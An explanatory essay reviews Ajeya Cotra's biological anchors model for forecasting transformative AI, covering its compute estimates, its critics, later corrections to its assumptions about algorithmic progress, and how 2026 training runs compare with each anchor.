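A language model needs far more training text than any person could read. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person some 3,000 years to read. Moravec's figure for the brain is the computing speed needed to run it, so it leaves out the computation needed for learning. A forecaster who expects engineers to produce a mind by training needs to know how much total computation the training takes and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

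Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked this out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report the foundation had requested. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that the foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, or AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to human-level machine intelligence, but a model could transform the economy and still be bad at some things people do well.

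### How much training it takes

A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used as a guess at the computing needed to train such a model. Cotra used six. For four of them, she calculated the training computation as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the amount of computing the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. $P$ is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples the model needs to learn from. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be about a second for guessing the next word and years for running a company.

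Cotra set $F$ at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the neural networks of 2020 were less efficient than brains. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $K = 1{,}700$, it needs about two examples per parameter, or 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP in total for each second of horizon. Training therefore takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a 32-second horizon, 2 × 10^35 for nine hours and 2 × 10^38 for a year. Her own medians are 2 to 20 times lower because she gave every input a range of values.

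| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing a brain does by age 32, plus an allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
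| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

All these figures assume 2020 algorithms. The weights total 35% below the medium-horizon anchor and 35% above it, so the overall median is close to that anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is enough computation to run the finished model at human speed for about 100 billion years.

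The lifetime figure starts from a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. DeepMind had already used about a tenth of that to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already and made a fortune. Programs also needed much more experience than people. AlphaStar, for example, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She therefore raised the median to 10^27 FLOP, and then to 10^28 after giving less weight to amounts that companies could already afford.

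She was most uncertain about the horizon. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that evolution had selected for this ability over whole lifetimes. Each comparison of two models to see which learns better might then take months or years of experience. But trainers might avoid the wait by rewarding steps that usually lead to good results, or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. She used the medium horizon as a compromise between these possibilities.

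The genome anchor needs 400,000 times fewer parameters than the neural network anchors, since the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Evolution searched among small genomes that build large brains, and perhaps programmers could do the same. Cotra was skeptical, partly because nobody had trained a program to pick up a new video game as quickly as a person. If the idea were right, that training would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary neural network.

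Cotra estimated evolution's total computation at 10^41 FLOP by assuming that 10^21 tiny worms each performed 10,000 FLOP/s for the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. The worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons between them, a thirtieth of the number Shulman and Bostrom allowed for all animals. Using Shulman and Bostrom's count with Cotra's computing per neuron would raise the total to about 3 × 10^42 FLOP, which makes little difference on this scale. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives Cotra's estimate as 10^45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high.

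### Evolution as a rough upper limit

Cotra estimated a roughly 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Evolution had found human intelligence with that much through blind search, and engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Programs had also matched animals at some skills, such as recognizing objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computing. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used less computing than evolution did in a second.

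But the estimate of 10^41 FLOP doesn't account for the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom examined, so it may describe an unusually lucky planet. If only one in a billion planets with life produces intelligence, a faithful rerun of evolution would need about 10^50 FLOP on average, and a rerun with only 10^41 would nearly always fail. In that case, the estimate would not be an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence.

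Someone who sees a 50% chance that evolution needed this much luck could move half the evolution anchor's weight to "none of these". This would lower the chance of transformative AI this century by at most five percentage points, with nearly all of the reduction coming after 2050. The anchors that require less computation depend mainly on how neural networks improve with more training. But a reader who doubts that neural networks can be extended that far would lose the main independent reason to think that a big enough search would succeed.

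### When somebody can pay for it

Cotra then combined trends in spending, computing prices and algorithms. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, up from about $1 million for AlphaStar, and the cost to double every two years after that. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the limits she set. Spending would rise no higher than 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, about twice the share that the Manhattan and Apollo projects took. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, until the total reduction reached one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

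On these assumptions, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. By 2040, spending would be 180 times as high and each dollar would buy 64 times as much computing, so the largest run would use about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. If algorithms had become 250 times as efficient since 2020, that run would be equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the unit used in the table. This is well above the short-horizon median but only a thirtieth of the medium-horizon median.

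Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. She thought the model was too optimistic about the near future because it ignored obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it was too pessimistic about the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI.

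### Criticisms and replies

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* largely to attack this forecast. Cotra assumed the requirement would fall as algorithms improved, but Yudkowsky expected new ideas that no smooth trend could capture. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that most of this was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out but still finds the method useful for setting limits. If training one enormous model would work by some date, a better idea can only bring that date forward. This is a good reply to the charge that Cotra ruled out new ideas. But it makes 2052 an upper limit rather than a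 best guess, whereas Cotra had used the model to choose her own median.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough growth even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied that forecasters can reasonably assume this, just as they assume that no asteroid will hit Earth. How much the assumption matters depends on the anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* breaks down the growth Cotra expected over 30 years into about 6 orders of magnitude from spending, 3.5 from cheaper computing and 3.5 from algorithms. Without the cheaper computing, the largest run of 2050 would be equivalent to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, enough for the short-horizon median but 100 times too little for the medium-horizon one. Nostalgebraist was right, then, about the anchors given most of the weight.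 His passing remark that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little research turned out to matter more.

Uncertainty about the brain figure creates even more uncertainty in the training estimate. A model that does ten times as much computing per second also has ten times as many parameters and so needs about six times as many examples, which raises the total training computation 63-fold. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain therefore implies a range of about seven orders of magnitude for training. Even so, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by only about five years at the rates Cotra assumed, much the same as in Moravec's forecasts.

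David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* is most critical of the draft's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors, which treats them as rival hypotheses and averages their probabilities. If the short-horizon and long-horizon figures were instead two equally good measurements of one quantity, it would make sense to combine them into a single peak halfway between them, near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with little probability at 10^31 or 10^38. Averaging seems the better choice because the anchors contradict each other about how training works, so a compromise between them may not describe anything real.

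Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for each trend instead of a range. He also expected faster algorithmic progress, and his 2022 revision had a median of 2036.

Other forecasters thought Cotra's trends were much too fast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model and got a median date of about 2090. Most of the difference from Cotra's date came from the superforecasters' lower estimates of spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and that cost to double every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050.

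Actual spending had already passed the 2024 figure when Hadshar wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include running models as well as training them, so they aren't directly comparable with the forecast, but the superforecasters' trend could hold only if a single training run made up a very small part of them. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, where they expected the computing needed for one image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years.

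### What Cotra got wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, partly because her earlier estimate of how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025 was about ten times too low. She had based it on an older chip and on rental prices that big companies don't pay.

The next year, Tom Davidson published a related model for Open Philanthropy that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as much computing as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020. Davidson's median forecast was 2043, compared with 2053 without the speedup from AI.

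In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. Alexander reports that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation for the largest training runs growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and prices, but they had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

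Alexander says the two forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute. This is probably a slip, since 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth in physical computation, and Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply out to only about 2.4-fold a year. The difference matters because the largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, nearly twelve orders of magnitude below her overall median:

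| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for what she expected) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data, used by Crox) | 12 | 2032 |

The slowest rate gives Cotra's actual median. This is partly luck, because her model also included a jump in spending before 2025 and limits on later growth, which roughly offset each other. But the table shows that a forecast can get the requirement about right and still be off by twenty years.

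Her figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 needed 44 times less training computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, poorly defined goal than on a single test. Keeping the 16-month figure would have brought the table's first date forward only to about 2044, so her adjustment explains less than half of the twenty years. The rest comes from using image recognition as a guide to language models. Alexander says later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

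Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Publishing her estimate still seems to have been the right choice, although one reader of *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* thinks it was a mistake to publish a number that needed so many warnings. Because she published each input separately, Crox could identify the wrong one and replace it, which nobody can do with a date based only on intuition.

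Alexander also assesses the critics, finding that AI methods have not changed as radically as Yudkowsky expected, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050. His case against the short-horizon anchor is less convincing. He considers it ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds or hours, yet are not transformative. But the length of task a model can do is different from the length of experience it learned from. Cotra had suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. Language models that started by predicting the next word can now complete a day's programming, which is evidence for her suggestion, though companies have also trained recent models on longer tasks.

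### Training runs in 2026

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve have kept rising. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, become useless for comparisons once the best models get nearly everything right. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Ho and colleagues got around this by estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models on one common scale, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation, sixfold progress would cover twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

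AI companies usually keep their training computation secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This is less than a quarter of the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Cotra had expected the largest run of 2025 to use. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, are close to her figure, so she was about right on physical computation, but a company with better algorithms can evidently train a more capable model with less of it.

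The Chinese news site IT之家 quotes Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, as saying that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, and that training computation is a poorer guide to the pace of progress than people assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Kaplan shows that Anthropic's models have steadily improved at predicting text, but cautions that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

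To compare a training run of 10^26 FLOP with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert it to the compute that 2020 algorithms would need for the same result. That is 7 × 10^28 FLOP if algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, or 5 × 10^30 FLOP if they improved sixfold a year.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Position of a 2026 run, threefold progress | Position of a 2026 run, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
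| Lifetime | 10^28 | 7 times above | 470 times above |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 140 times below | 2 times below |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 41,000 times below | 640 times below |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 410,000 times below | 6,400 times below |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 1.4 billion times below | 21 million times below |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 1.4 trillion times below | 21 billion times below |

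The lifetime anchor has already been tested. Training runs have passed even its adjusted median, and AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though existing models could still lead to one. The short-horizon anchor is being tested now. The table can't show whether the other anchors are right, and its conversion is rough because efficiency gains on today's benchmarks may not carry over to a model that learns as well as a person.

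If physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, a training run would reach the medium-horizon median about five and a half years from 2026 with threefold annual algorithmic progress, or about three years with sixfold. If companies instead keep their runs near 10^26 FLOP and rely on algorithms alone, it would take about twelve years at the threefold rate or five at the sixfold rate. Even the sixfold rate may be too low for the next few years if AI is now speeding up research on algorithms, as Davidson's model predicted.

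There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic in 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work on research probably caused most of the increase. Cotra, who now works at METR, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

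### What forecasters expect now

Expert forecasts have moved less than Crox's recalculation. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June, gives medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

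These dates look similar to Cotra's original median, but the panel's milestone is much more demanding. AI only has to be capable enough to change the economy to count as transformative, while a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered before METR's findings about Anthropic came out.

The superforecasters seem to have shortened their timelines a great deal, though the questions were worded too differently to say by how many years. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability was 13% for artificial general intelligence by 2070 and less than 4% for transformative AI, which the organizers defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Even in 2022 their answers weren't consistent, since 26% gave artificial general intelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by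 the end of 2072.
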